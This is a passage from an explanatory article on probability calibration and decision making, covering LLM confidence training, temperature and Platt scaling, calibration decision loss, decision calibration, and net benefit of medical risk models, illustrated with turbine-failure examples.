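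The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 20,000 questions. Each question came with several paragraphs, but the researchers had sometimes removed the relevant ones. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, including mathematics, trivia and science.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
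|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The figures in the second row are consistent with a model that states nearly 100% confidence every time. The model in that row answered correctly 63% of the time, and its ECE was 37 points, the difference between that accuracy and 100%. Its confidence had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

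Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the term reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but the second model also reached 0.10.

The results on other sets matter more to an operator, because real questions rarely match the training set. On those sets, the Brier term cut the error by more than half compared with the ordinary reward, to 21 points, but that is still far too much for a decision with a threshold of 5%. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. These results come from a small model, and larger ones might generalize to new subjects better or worse.

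Part of the gain came from having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before it stated a number. Without the analysis, the ECE on similar questions was 0.09 instead of 0.03. But adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the change in reward.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

A developer can often improve the probabilities without retraining the network. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

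pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% with T = 1, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% with T = 2. The class with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

To choose T, the developer runs the network on cases that it did not see in training. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) writes out the quantity to minimise, which is the total logarithmic score on those cases:

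−Σᵢ ln pᵢ(T)

where pᵢ(T) is the rescaled probability of the class that case i really belongs to. A computer can find the best T in a fraction of a second.

Guo and colleagues tried the method on image and text classifiers.

| Task | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes (110-layer network) | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Large photographs, 1,000 classes (161-layer network) | 6.3% | 2.0% |
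| News messages, 20 topics | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters articles, 8 topics | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The Reuters classifier was already well calibrated, so it had little to gain. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers instead of a single number, raised the error on the small photographs to 25.5% because it fitted the noise in the held-out cases.

Platt scaling is for events that either happen or don't. It takes the network's logit z for the event and fits two numbers, a and b:

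q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. The b matters when all the estimates are too high or all are too low. Suppose a monitor gives a 2% probability of failure for turbines that fail 8% of the time, and all its estimates are too low by the same amount in log odds. Platt scaling can add 1.45 to every log odds, which raises 2% to 8% and 90% to 97.5%. Temperature scaling with T = 1.59 also raises 2% to 8%, but it lowers 90% to 80%, when 90% was already too low.

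When a model only states a probability, a developer can convert it to log odds and use the result as z. Temperature scaling would fail on the estimates for the mathematical conjectures, because it never moves a probability across 50%, and the model gave at least 50% to problems that it usually failed to solve. Subtracting about 2.8 from the log odds would make the average estimate match the success rate. A stated 50% would become about 6%, and a stated 90% about 36%. These figures are rough because the data include only nine successes, but a mathematician could plan with them far more safely than with the original estimates.

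### What rescaling cannot repair

For a yes-or-no event, both methods keep the estimates in the same order if a is positive, so they leave the AUC unchanged and cannot help a model that ranks cases badly. The model that Damani and colleagues trained only on right answers stated nearly 100% every time, so rescaling could at best replace each number with about 63%. Those estimates would be calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The token probabilities of the same model's answers had an almost equally bad ECE of 0.36, but their AUC was 0.72, so rescaling could make them useful.

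Adjusting estimates with a formula that uses only the original estimate also leaves errors within groups. If coastal and inland turbines both have an estimated 4% chance of failure, the formula will give both the same new estimate, even if the coastal ones fail far more often.

Changed conditions are the most serious problem in practice. Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used to fit a correction come from the same distribution as the cases met in use. A correction fitted to turbines in a mild climate may be wrong in a desert, and one fitted to a language model may be wrong for the next version of that model. The second model that Damani and colleagues used to estimate confidence had an ECE of 0.07 on familiar questions but 0.24 on the other sets, which shows how much less reliable a learned correction can become when the questions change. Developers can refit the correction once they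 have outcomes from the new conditions, but until then they have no evidence that the old one still works.

### Whether a model acts on the probabilities it states

When a program compares a probability estimate with a threshold, the estimate automatically determines the action. But many language models now work as agents that choose their own actions, and the probabilities an agent states, even if well calibrated, help only if its choices are consistent with them.

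Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested this agreement in simulated laboratory research. Five language models searched for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions in seven datasets, proposing a batch of experiments in each round and then receiving the results. Another language model read their written reasoning and estimated the probability they gave each ingredient of being part of the best candidate. The researchers compared these estimates with probabilities derived from the models' choices of experiments and found a correlation of 0.76 over more than 670,000 comparisons.

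The models' choices therefore followed their reasoning fairly closely. The figure may be somewhat too high, since the second model read the same text that led to the choices, although it often gave substantial probability to options that were not chosen. A high correlation also doesn't show that the stated probabilities equal the ones a model acts on. An agent that states risks of 2%, 4% and 8% but acts as if they were twice as high has a correlation of 1. With a threshold of 5%, it would stop the turbine at a stated risk of 4%, because it acts as if the risk were 8%.

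The probabilities themselves were less sound, which shows that an agent can act consistently on estimates that are wrong. If a forecaster expects its estimate to rise from 30% to 40% after the next result, its estimate should already be 40%, so the direction of its revisions should be unpredictable. In this experiment the revisions were predictable, and their pattern showed that the models overreacted to each new batch of results.

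The models' stated plans predicted their behaviour less well than their probabilities did. The models wrote about exploring unfamiliar options in 92% of their reasoning texts, but they kept choosing candidates close to ones they had already seen. The strength of the stated intention did not correlate with how much the model explored on two of three measures, and correlated only weakly on the third. Akke and colleagues think the models were trying to explore and failing, because removing the earlier results from the prompt restored exploration. Giving the models a statistical tool that reported uncertainties also helped, but only partly.

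An operator who plans to let an agent stop turbines on its own should therefore test the agent's decisions as well as its estimates. The operator could give the agent past cases with the losses stated, record the risk it reports and the action it takes, and count how often it lets a turbine run after reporting a risk above 5%.

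## When a decision maker can act on an estimate as if it were true

Suppose a monitor estimates that a turbine has a 10% chance of failing. The operator's simplest option is to trust that estimate and choose the action that would have the lowest expected loss if the risk really were 10%. This action is the best response to the estimate. If the estimates are calibrated, always choosing the best response gives the lowest expected loss anyone can achieve from the estimates alone, even if many of the turbines given 10% have a true risk far from 10%.

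### The best-response theorem

Write L(a, y) for the loss from action a when the outcome is y, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it doesn't. At an estimate of p, the expected loss of action a is

p × L(a, 1) + (1 − p) × L(a, 0)

and the best response is the action that makes this smallest. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, describe what calibrated estimates offer to anyone who uses them this way:

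- No regrets: no other rule that chooses an action from the estimate alone has a lower average loss.
- No surprises: the average loss that the decision maker expects equals the average loss they incur.

To prove this, consider all the cases with the same estimate v. A rule that uses only the estimate takes the same action a in every one of them. Because the estimates are calibrated, the event happens in a share v of these cases, so their average loss is v × L(a, 1) + (1 − v) × L(a, 0). This is the expected loss that the decision maker calculated. The best response is the action that minimizes it, so no other action would give a lower average loss in these cases. The same holds for every value of v, and therefore for all the cases together. A rule that picks actions at random does no better, because its loss is an average of the losses of fixed actions.

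Forecaster B from the earlier comparison gave 200 cases an estimate of 40% and 800 cases an estimate of 2.5%. Suppose the cases are turbines, both estimates matched the actual failure rates, and the losses are the usual 1 for a needless stop and 19 for a missed failure. The best response to the estimates is to stop the 200 and run the 800, with an expected loss of 120 + 380, or 500. The actual loss is also 500, because 120 of the stopped turbines were sound and 20 of the others failed. The loss would have been 900 if all the turbines had been stopped, 1,900 if all had been run, and 2,300 if the 200 had been run and the 800 stopped.

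Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that estimates must be calibrated if the best response to them is optimal in every decision problem. One problem is enough to show this. Suppose the decision maker names a number a between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of (a − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best response to an estimate p is to name p. If the event happens in a share o of the cases with estimate p, naming o instead would have reduced the average loss in those cases by (p − o)². This reduction is zero only if p = o, so the best response is optimal in this problem only if the estimates are calibrated.

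### Conditions on the theorem

The theorem holds only under certain conditions.

- The losses are correct. An operator who enters 19 for a missed failure that really costs 99 will use a threshold of 5% when it should be 1%.
- The goal is the lowest average loss. Someone who would pay extra to avoid a rare disaster has a different goal.
- The cases come from the population in which the estimates are calibrated.
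- The action doesn't change the outcome that the estimate is about. For a turbine, the estimate has to mean the chance of failure if the machine keeps running, since stopping it prevents the failure.

The first condition is stricter than it looks, because losses often differ from case to case. Suppose 1,000 turbines each have an estimated failure probability of 4%, and 40 of them would fail if run. Half of the turbines supply hospitals, where a missed failure costs 99, so the threshold for stopping those is 1%. The operator stops the hospital turbines and runs the rest. But the hospital turbines have been better maintained, and only 2 of them would fail, compared with 38 of the others. The operator loses 498 by stopping hospital turbines that would not have failed and 722 from failures among the others, or 1,220 in total. Running the hospital turbines and stopping the others would have cost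 660. The estimates are calibrated over all 1,000 turbines, but the operator needed them to be calibrated separately for hospital turbines and the rest.

The theorem also compares the best response only with rules that use the estimate alone, so an engineer who uses the estimate and listens to the turbine may do better.

Both guarantees are about averages. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) warn in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that a hospital with calibrated estimates still can't promise an individual patient a low expected loss. The supplier of the estimates makes the guarantee to the hospital, which treats many patients.

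### The size of an error and its cost

Estimates are never perfectly calibrated, so a decision maker needs to know how serious the consequences of an error would be. The table shows three groups of 1,000 turbines, each with a single estimate, and an operator who stops any turbine whose estimate is above 5%.

| Estimate | Actual failure rate | Best response | Expected loss | Actual loss | Loss from the other action |
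|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Stop all | 900 | 980 | 380 |
| 40% | 20% | Stop all | 600 | 800 | 3,800 |
| 4% | 6% | Run all | 760 | 1,140 | 940 |

If the estimate is 10% and the actual rate is 2%, the operator stops 980 sound turbines at a cost of 980 units, when running the whole group would have cost 380. The 8-point error wastes 600 units. If the estimate is 40% and the actual rate is 20%, the error is 20 points, but stopping the turbines is still right. The only harm is that the operator budgeted for a loss of 600 units and lost 800. If the estimate is 6% and the actual rate is 4%, an error of only 2 points wastes 200 units.

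For a needless stop that costs c, a missed failure that costs m, a threshold t and an actual rate o, the waste per turbine is

(c + m) × |o − t|

if the estimate and the actual rate are on opposite sides of the threshold, and zero otherwise. The estimate itself doesn't appear in the formula. An estimate of 90% for turbines that fail 2% of the time wastes the same 600 units as an estimate of 10%, because the operator stops them either way.

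Budget errors, by contrast, grow in proportion to the gap between the estimate and the actual rate, and the same gap produces an error 19 times as large when the turbines run as when the operator stops them. So the 2-point gap in the last row produces a larger budget error (380 units) than the 20-point gap in the row above it (200 units).

### Calibration decision loss

A developer who supplies estimates to many users doesn't know all their thresholds for acting. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, therefore propose measuring miscalibration by how much the worst-affected user loses by trusting the estimates. For a given decision problem, this loss is the average payoff the user would get if every estimate were replaced with the actual frequency of the event among the cases that received that estimate, minus the average payoff from trusting the original estimates.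 The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such loss over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only when the estimates are perfectly calibrated.

In one example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% of those in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between estimate and frequency, is 20 points. But someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing by acting on these estimates, because the corrected estimates would lead to the same choice every day.

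Another user of the same forecasts could lose a lot. Suppose someone gets 1 for guessing the weather correctly, 0 for guessing wrongly, and 0.61 for declining to guess. If the forecasts were right, a guess would earn 0.60 on average, so this user always declines. A guess actually earns 0.80 on average, so they lose an average of 0.19 every day. This is close to the largest possible loss, which is the forecaster's CDL of 0.20.

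Hu and Wu prove that, for any forecaster,

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The upper limit follows from the formula for waste. With payoffs between 0 and 1, c and m are each at most 1, so c + m is at most 2. An error causes waste only if the threshold lies between the estimate and the actual rate, so |o − t| can't exceed the gap between them. The waste is therefore at most twice the gap, and its average is at most twice the ECE. The same limit holds for problems with more than two actions because they break down into combinations of two-action problems. The lower limit comes from the problem of naming a number, where the loss from trusting the estimates is the average squared gap.

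Two forecasters with nearly the same expected calibration error (ECE) can cause very different losses for people who act on their estimates. If one forecaster reports 49.9% in every case and the event happens 55% of the time, its ECE is about 5 points. Someone who bets on the likelier outcome according to this forecaster will always bet against the event and win 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10. The other forecaster's estimates are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 points too high. Its ECE is also 5 points, but by a calculation in Gopalan and Hu's survey, no user loses more than 0.0026. Whatever threshold a user has for acting, only about one estimate in nineteen is close enough above it to lead to the wrong action, and in those cases the two actions have nearly the same expected payoff.

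ECE overstates the harm when estimates are spread out, because it counts every gap in full, while any one user is harmed only by gaps that cross their own threshold. Hu and Wu use this to get a better guarantee for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next prediction. Even if an adversary picks the outcomes, their algorithm makes the expected CDL shrink almost as fast as 1/√T over T predictions, which no algorithm can do for ECE.

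### Almost calibrated and always wrong

Smoother measures of calibration can err in the opposite direction, giving a forecaster a low error even when acting on its estimates does serious harm. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster that puts the chance of rain at 50.01% before every dry day and 49.99% before every rainy one, with equal numbers of each. Moving each estimate by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. Yet a person who takes an umbrella only when the estimate is above 50% will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every rainy one. If the forecaster always said 50%, the same person would choose correctly half the time.

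The same thing can happen at any threshold. Suppose stopping a sound turbine loses 1 unit and running a failing one loses 19, so the operator stops any turbine whose estimated chance of failure is above 5%. Of 1,000 turbines, 50 will fail, and a monitor gives 4.99% to those 50 and 5.01% to the 950 sound ones. The operator stops every sound turbine, losing 950 units, and runs every failing one, losing another 950. If the monitor had given every turbine 5%, the operator would have lost only 950 units in total, whether they stopped all the turbines or ran them all.

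The ECE is high in the umbrella example, at 50.01 points. But it is almost as high for the forecaster in Gopalan and Hu's earlier example, whose estimates of 49.9% and 50.1% are always on the right side of a 50% threshold. Smooth calibration error is near zero for both. So neither measure distinguishes the forecaster that leads to bad decisions here from the one that leads to perfect decisions.

Real monitors are unlikely to produce such estimates, but the example shows that estimates close to calibrated ones are not always safe to act on. A user can get a weaker guarantee by adding random noise to each estimate before comparing it with the threshold. If the noise moves the turbine estimates by about a percentage point in either direction, the operator will stop about half of the sound turbines and half of the failing ones, and lose about 950, the same as if every estimate were 5%.

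Adding more noise hides more of the harmful pattern but also makes more of the good estimates less accurate. Hartline and colleagues show that the right amount of noise gives a forecaster at an average distance ε from calibration an ECE and a CDL of the order of √ε. No correction that uses only the estimates, without seeing outcomes, can guarantee a better order. For a distance of 0.01 percentage points, the square root is 1 percentage point, so the guaranteed bound is a hundred times the distance, before any constant factor.

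### Decision calibration

Full calibration becomes very hard to test when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a program gives a probability to each of seven skin conditions, in steps of 10%. It can produce 8,008 different sets of probabilities, and a tester would need enough patients with each set to compare its probabilities with how often those patients had each condition. With finer steps or more conditions, the number of sets grows until testing them all is impractical.

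Zhao and colleagues propose testing only for errors that could affect a decision. A doctor who uses patients' estimated probabilities to decide whom to treat sorts them into two groups. Decision calibration requires the average estimates in each group to match how often the outcomes occur there. For a turbine operator with a single threshold of 5%, the average estimate for turbines above the threshold should match the share of them that fail, and the same should hold for turbines below it.

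In the following example, the estimates pass both checks although every one of them is wrong.

| Estimate | Turbines | Failures | Actual rate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 150 | 30% | Stop |
| 10% | 500 | 100 | 20% | Stop |
| 4.5% | 500 | 0 | 0% | Run |
| 1.5% | 500 | 30 | 6% | Run |

The turbines that the operator stops have an average estimated failure probability of 25%, and 25% of them fail. For those that keep running, both figures are 3%. Although the ECE is more than 7 points, the operator expects to lose 750 + 570 = 1,320 and loses exactly that. Running all the stopped turbines would increase the loss, and so would stopping all the running ones.

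The operator could save 100 units with one other rule, which is to stop the turbines at 1.5% and run those at 4.5%. Unlike full calibration, decision calibration doesn't rule out such an improvement. But nobody would think of this rule without separate data on the two groups.

Fewer tests are enough only when the set of decisions is limited. A yes-or-no estimate that has to pass the two checks at every possible threshold must be fully calibrated. But for estimates with many outcomes, Zhao and colleagues show that a tester can check them for all decision makers who choose among a given number of actions, using a number of cases that grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the division of the estimates into regions that gives the largest average errors, then shifts the estimates in each region to remove those errors.

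Weaker forms of calibration protect only some decision makers. Many developers of image classifiers calibrate only the confidence in the top answer. This is enough for a user who either accepts that answer or says "I don't know", provided that every wrong answer is equally harmful. It does not protect a doctor for whom a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary treatment.

Zhao and colleagues tested the recalibration algorithm on a network that classified seven types of skin lesion with about 90% accuracy. They based the losses for treating and not treating on medical knowledge. Before recalibration, a hospital would generally have expected a much lower loss than it incurred. Afterward, expected and actual losses nearly matched. The gap also shrank for 500 random sets of losses with three actions each. The decisions themselves improved only slightly, so a hospital would gain mainly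 by knowing its losses in advance. The benefit was smaller for photographs in 1,000 classes, though the algorithm performed better than an established alternative.

### Acting on partly calibrated estimates

An operator who buys a monitor may know only that its estimates meet some weaker standard. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) work out how a cautious person should act in that situation. They consider every pattern of actual frequencies compatible with the standard and look for the decision rule with the highest worst-case average payoff.

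With full calibration, only one pattern is possible, so the cautious rule is to act on each estimate as if it were true. With no standard, any estimate could go with any true risk, so the rule ignores the estimates and takes the action with the best worst case. Standards between these two lead to intermediate rules. If the operator knows only that the average estimate over all turbines, 4.8%, is right, the cautious rule is to act on 4.8% every time and let all the turbines run, even those with an estimate of 40%. If the monitor's estimates are right on average within bins, the operator should act on the bin's average. The operator should therefore stop a turbine with an estimate of 4% in a bin that averages 6%, because only the bin's average is known to be right.

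The need for caution disappears as soon as the estimates are decision calibrated for the user's own problem, rather than fading gradually as the standard rises. Let V be the payoff that the estimates predict for the best response. Decision calibration makes this prediction correct on average, so the best response earns V in every case compatible with the standard. In one such case, all the estimates are exactly right and no other rule can earn more than V, so no other rule has a better worst case than the best response.

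This explains why the operator in the last table should still trust the monitor. Stopping at 1.5% and running at 4.5% happened to save 100 units, but if the estimates had been right, those choices would have cost more. The argument also holds when the estimates pass further tests, and for several users at once if the estimates are decision calibrated for each of their problems. A developer who knows the customers' thresholds can therefore aim for much less than full calibration.

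When the user can't influence the developer, ordinary training may still supply a partial standard. If engineers train a network with a linear final layer to minimise squared error, and the training converges, the network's errors will be uncorrelated with its estimates on the training population. Kiyani and colleagues based a cautious rule on this fact and tested it on two datasets. In one, a bicycle-hire company sets its daily capacity at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the normal level. In the other, an investor chooses among three levels of investment in housing. The table shows average payoffs, first on ordinary test data and then on outcomes that the researchers altered to lower the best response's payoff as much as the standard allows.

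| Data | Best response | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycles, altered | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, altered | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The cautious rule's payoff is 2% to 4% lower than the best response's on ordinary data and 5% to 7% higher in the worst case. The bicycle company would have to think the altered outcomes had at least a 37% chance of occurring to prefer the cautious rule on average, and the investor at least 45%. Those outcomes are artificial, so most users would probably do better with the best response unless they had a specific reason to distrust the forecasts. The experiments confirm that the rule works as the theory predicts, but they can't show how often real conditions are that bad.

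### What a test can establish

Gopalan and colleagues point out that users cannot certify that a monitor's CDL is low from a finite sample without further assumptions. The CDL compares the best response to the estimates with every possible way of reinterpreting them, and if each estimate occurs only once in the sample, a reinterpretation can match every outcome by chance.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy is to compare the best response to the estimates only with reinterpretations that preserve the estimates' order, so that a higher estimate never means a lower risk. Testers can measure how much a user loses by not using such a reinterpretation from a reasonable number of cases. Surprisingly, they can't do the same for reinterpretations that are only required to change gradually with the estimate. Gopalan and colleagues also show that isotonic regression does about as well as the best order-preserving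 correction for every user, whatever their loss function. A developer can therefore apply it without knowing who will use the estimates.

This leaves out errors in the order of the estimates. If turbines with an estimate of 2% fail 8% of the time and those with an estimate of 8% fail 2% of the time, no order-preserving correction can help. Bairaktari and colleagues therefore allow any reinterpretation of the estimates but ask users to round them before acting. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), matches the coarseness of the rounding to the size of the error. A user who rounds this way loses at most four times the SCDL compared with the best reassignment of their actions. The error in measuring SCDL from T cases shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T, which is faster than for binned ECE.

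For the turbine operator, these general guarantees are too loose. With an SCDL of 0.02, the avoidable loss is at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the turbine losses run from 0 to 19, so the limit is 1.52 units per turbine, which is more than the operator would lose by stopping every machine. To guarantee an avoidable loss of at most 0.05 units per turbine, the SCDL would have to be below 0.0007, which would probably take millions of cases to verify. An operator who knows the threshold should instead check the estimates on either side of it.

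An accurate average is not enough when the forecast is a quantity, such as the number of days until a failure, and the loss doesn't rise in proportion to it. In *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat such losses as combinations of many features of the outcome, each with its own forecast. They prove that testing decision calibration for exact best responses requires a number of cases that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of features, which may be infinite.

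The requirement disappears if users respond less abruptly. Tang and colleagues model users who choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−β × expected loss), where a higher β makes the user more decisive. With β = 10, a turbine operator would stop 55% of turbines at an estimate of 5.1% and practically all of them at 10%. The number of cases then depends only on the number of actions and the precision the tester wants. As with Hartline's noise and Bairaktari's rounding, the user gives up the exact threshold, but loses little because the two actions have almost the same expected loss near it.

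### Whether calibration is necessary

Under the conditions of the best-response theorem, calibration is sufficient for good decisions. The argument about mission-critical systems also depends on calibration being necessary, but some decisions can be good without it.

Suppose a maintenance crew can inspect exactly 50 of 1,000 turbines this week. If the losses are the same for every turbine, the crew should inspect the 50 with the highest risk. A monitor that reported a tenth of each turbine's true risk would still lead it to the same 50. The crew needs a monitor that ranks the turbines well by risk (good discrimination), and calibration would not improve the choice.

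A fixed threshold doesn't require calibration either. Suppose a monitor always reports a quarter of the true risk, so that turbines with an estimate of 2% fail 8% of the time. An operator with records of past estimates and failures can compare cut-offs and find that stopping turbines above 1.25% gives the lowest loss. These are the same decisions the operator would make with a calibrated monitor and a 5% cut-off. Hu and Wu expect users to make this kind of adjustment, learning from experience that "40%" from a certain forecaster means 20%.

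But this operator has found the score at which 5% of turbines fail, which is one point on the monitor's calibration curve. That is part of the recalibration the developer left undone, and the operator needed outcome data to do it. Whether estimates must be calibrated before they reach users therefore depends on whether users can learn what the estimates mean. This is hard in at least three situations.

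The first case is when costs change. If electricity becomes scarce in winter and a needless stop costs 4 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 5% to 4/23, or 17.4%. With calibrated estimates, the operator can apply the new threshold the same day. An operator who kept the old cut-off of 1.25% would stop turbines with a true risk of 10%, at an expected loss of 3.6 each, compared with 1.9 for leaving them running. That operator could choose a new cut-off from the same records if they include enough turbines near it, but doing this for every possible cost would amount to recalibrating the monitor completely. Costs can also differ between turbines in the same week. If a missed failure costs 190 at one turbine and 19 at another, even the crew with 50 slots needs to know whether the first turbine's risk is 3% or 1% before ranking it against a 20% risk at the second.

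The second case is when many people use the same estimates. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that sells one diagnostic model to many hospitals, each with its own treatments and losses. To tune its own cut-off, a hospital would need to know what happened to its patients, which it may learn only years later or never. The developer can calibrate the estimates once for all the hospitals, using the best available outcome data.

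The third case is when a plan adds probabilities together, as in the charging-station example from *BIRD*. If the sites' true probabilities are 90%, 60%, 50% and 40%, the first and fourth are a better pair than the second and third, with a total of 1.3 rather than 1.1. Miscalibration can reverse that choice without changing the sites' ranking. An overconfident system that tripled the log odds of every site would report 99.9%, 77%, 50% and 23%. The totals would then be 1.23 and 1.27, so the planner would choose the worse pair. The planner has no cut-off to tune, because whether a site belongs in the plan depends on the probabilities of all the others.

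Estimates that are calibrated on average over all candidate sites may still be too high for the sites the program selects, if selection depends on something the individual estimates miss. A planner can check for this, in the spirit of decision calibration, by comparing the average estimate for sites chosen in past plans with the share of those sites that proved suitable.

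## Medical risk models: what unreliable estimates cost and what calibration misses

In 2012, Collins and Altman tested QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, on the records of 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham is an older American score modified by Britain's guideline body, NICE. Van Calster and colleagues report that the models' AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But at the traditional risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for preventive treatment, while NICE Framingham selected 206.

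QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham's estimates were too high, and many of the 96 extra men it classed as high risk had a real risk below 20%. The AUC doesn't show this error because it measures only how well a model ranks people by risk, and the two models ranked them about equally well. A clinic that only needed to find its 110 highest-risk men per 1,000 would therefore probably have done about as well with either model.

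Wrong estimates can also do harm when no threshold is involved. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. If its estimates are much too high, it gives couples false hope, even if it ranks them well by their chance of success.

### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how useful a model is at a given threshold. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose estimate is at least t. Among N patients, TP are treated and would have had the event, and FP are treated needlessly. Then:

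Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

The threshold t sets the weight on needless treatments. A doctor who treats at a risk of 20% accepts up to four needless treatments for each useful one, so each needless treatment counts for a quarter of a useful one. The turbine operator's calculation is the same, in different units. If c is the loss from a needless treatment and m is the loss from a missed event, then t/(1 − t) equals c/m, and the net benefit is the average loss avoided, compared with treating nobody, divided by m.

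The table compares two models at a threshold of 20%, for 1,000 patients of whom 100 would have the event.

| Policy | Treated | Would have had the event | Treated needlessly | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.25 = +0.05 |
| Model Y | 500 | 90 | 410 | 0.09 − 0.41 × 0.25 = −0.0125 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.25 = −0.125 |

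Model Y finds ten more events than Model X but causes 290 more unnecessary treatments. At this threshold, a hospital would do better treating nobody than using Model Y.

There is a simpler way to see this. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites the formula as

Net benefit = s × (o − t)/(1 − t)

where s is the share of patients treated and o is the event rate among them. A model is therefore better than treating nobody exactly when o is above the threshold. The rate is 40% for Model X and 18% for Model Y. Similarly, a model is better than treating everybody exactly when the event rate among the untreated patients is below the threshold. Both models pass that test, with rates of 2.5% and 2%.

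These figures have sampling error. Model Y's event rate of 18% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so a study of 1,000 patients could not rule out a true rate above 20%. Hoessly recommends showing this uncertainty and warns that net benefit is arbitrary if the threshold doesn't reflect the real harms and benefits of treatment.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015) report in *Calibration of risk prediction models* that using NICE Framingham to select patients for treatment was worse than treating nobody at thresholds of about 20% and higher. By Hoessly's rule, the event rate among the patients selected at those thresholds was too low to justify treating them.

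### When a model is worse than no model

Van Calster and Vickers simulated 500,000 patients for each of several settings to find out when miscalibration does this much damage. The settings had event rates of 1%, 20% or 70% and AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998. Because they had created the patients, they could calculate every true risk. They then distorted the risks by shifting the log odds or changing their spread, which left the AUC unchanged.

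Every distortion reduced the net benefit. Some also made the model worse than a policy of treating everyone alike.

| Estimates | Where the model could be worse than no model |
|---|---|
| Too high | At thresholds above the event rate, where treating nobody was better |
| Too low | At thresholds below the event rate, where treating everybody was better |
| Too extreme | In both ranges |
| Too moderate | Nowhere |

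This pattern reflects what doctors would do without a model. If the threshold is above the event rate, the average patient's risk is too low to justify treatment, so doctors without a model would do best to treat nobody. Estimates that are too high then lead them to treat patients who should have been left untreated. Estimates that are too moderate stay close to the event rate, so at worst doctors treat nobody, as they would have without the model. NICE Framingham fits the first row of the table because its estimates were too high and the 20% threshold was well above the event rate of 8.7% among men.

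Miscalibration did less harm when the AUC was high or the threshold was close to the event rate. So a hospital whose model has a high AUC can tolerate some miscalibration, but one with a mediocre AUC and a threshold far from the event rate can tolerate little.

Van Calster and Vickers also tested a model on real patients with testicular cancer. After chemotherapy, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation is useless if the tissue is benign. The model estimates the probability that it is benign. Its developers used data from 150 patients in Norway, of whom 52% had benign tissue. Van Calster and Vickers tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, of whom 27% did. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope was 0.53, so the estimates were much too extreme.

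A surgeon who considers a missed tumour far worse than a needless operation will skip surgery only if the tissue is very likely benign. At thresholds between 65% and 90%, using the model was worse than operating on everyone. Recalibration removed the problem, but the researchers tested the correction on the same patients they had used to fit it.

Being better than both uniform policies isn't a high enough standard, however. Suppose a third model treats 300 patients, of whom 85 would have the event. At a threshold of 20%, its net benefit is +0.031, which is better than treating nobody. But if recalibration removed 100 of those patients from treatment, only 5 of whom would have the event, the net benefit would rise to +0.05. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, also count this kind of lost benefit as clinical harm. Van Calster,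 Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, prove that moderate calibration is enough to keep a model from being worse than a uniform policy, a result that also follows from the best-response theorem.

### The same model at another hospital

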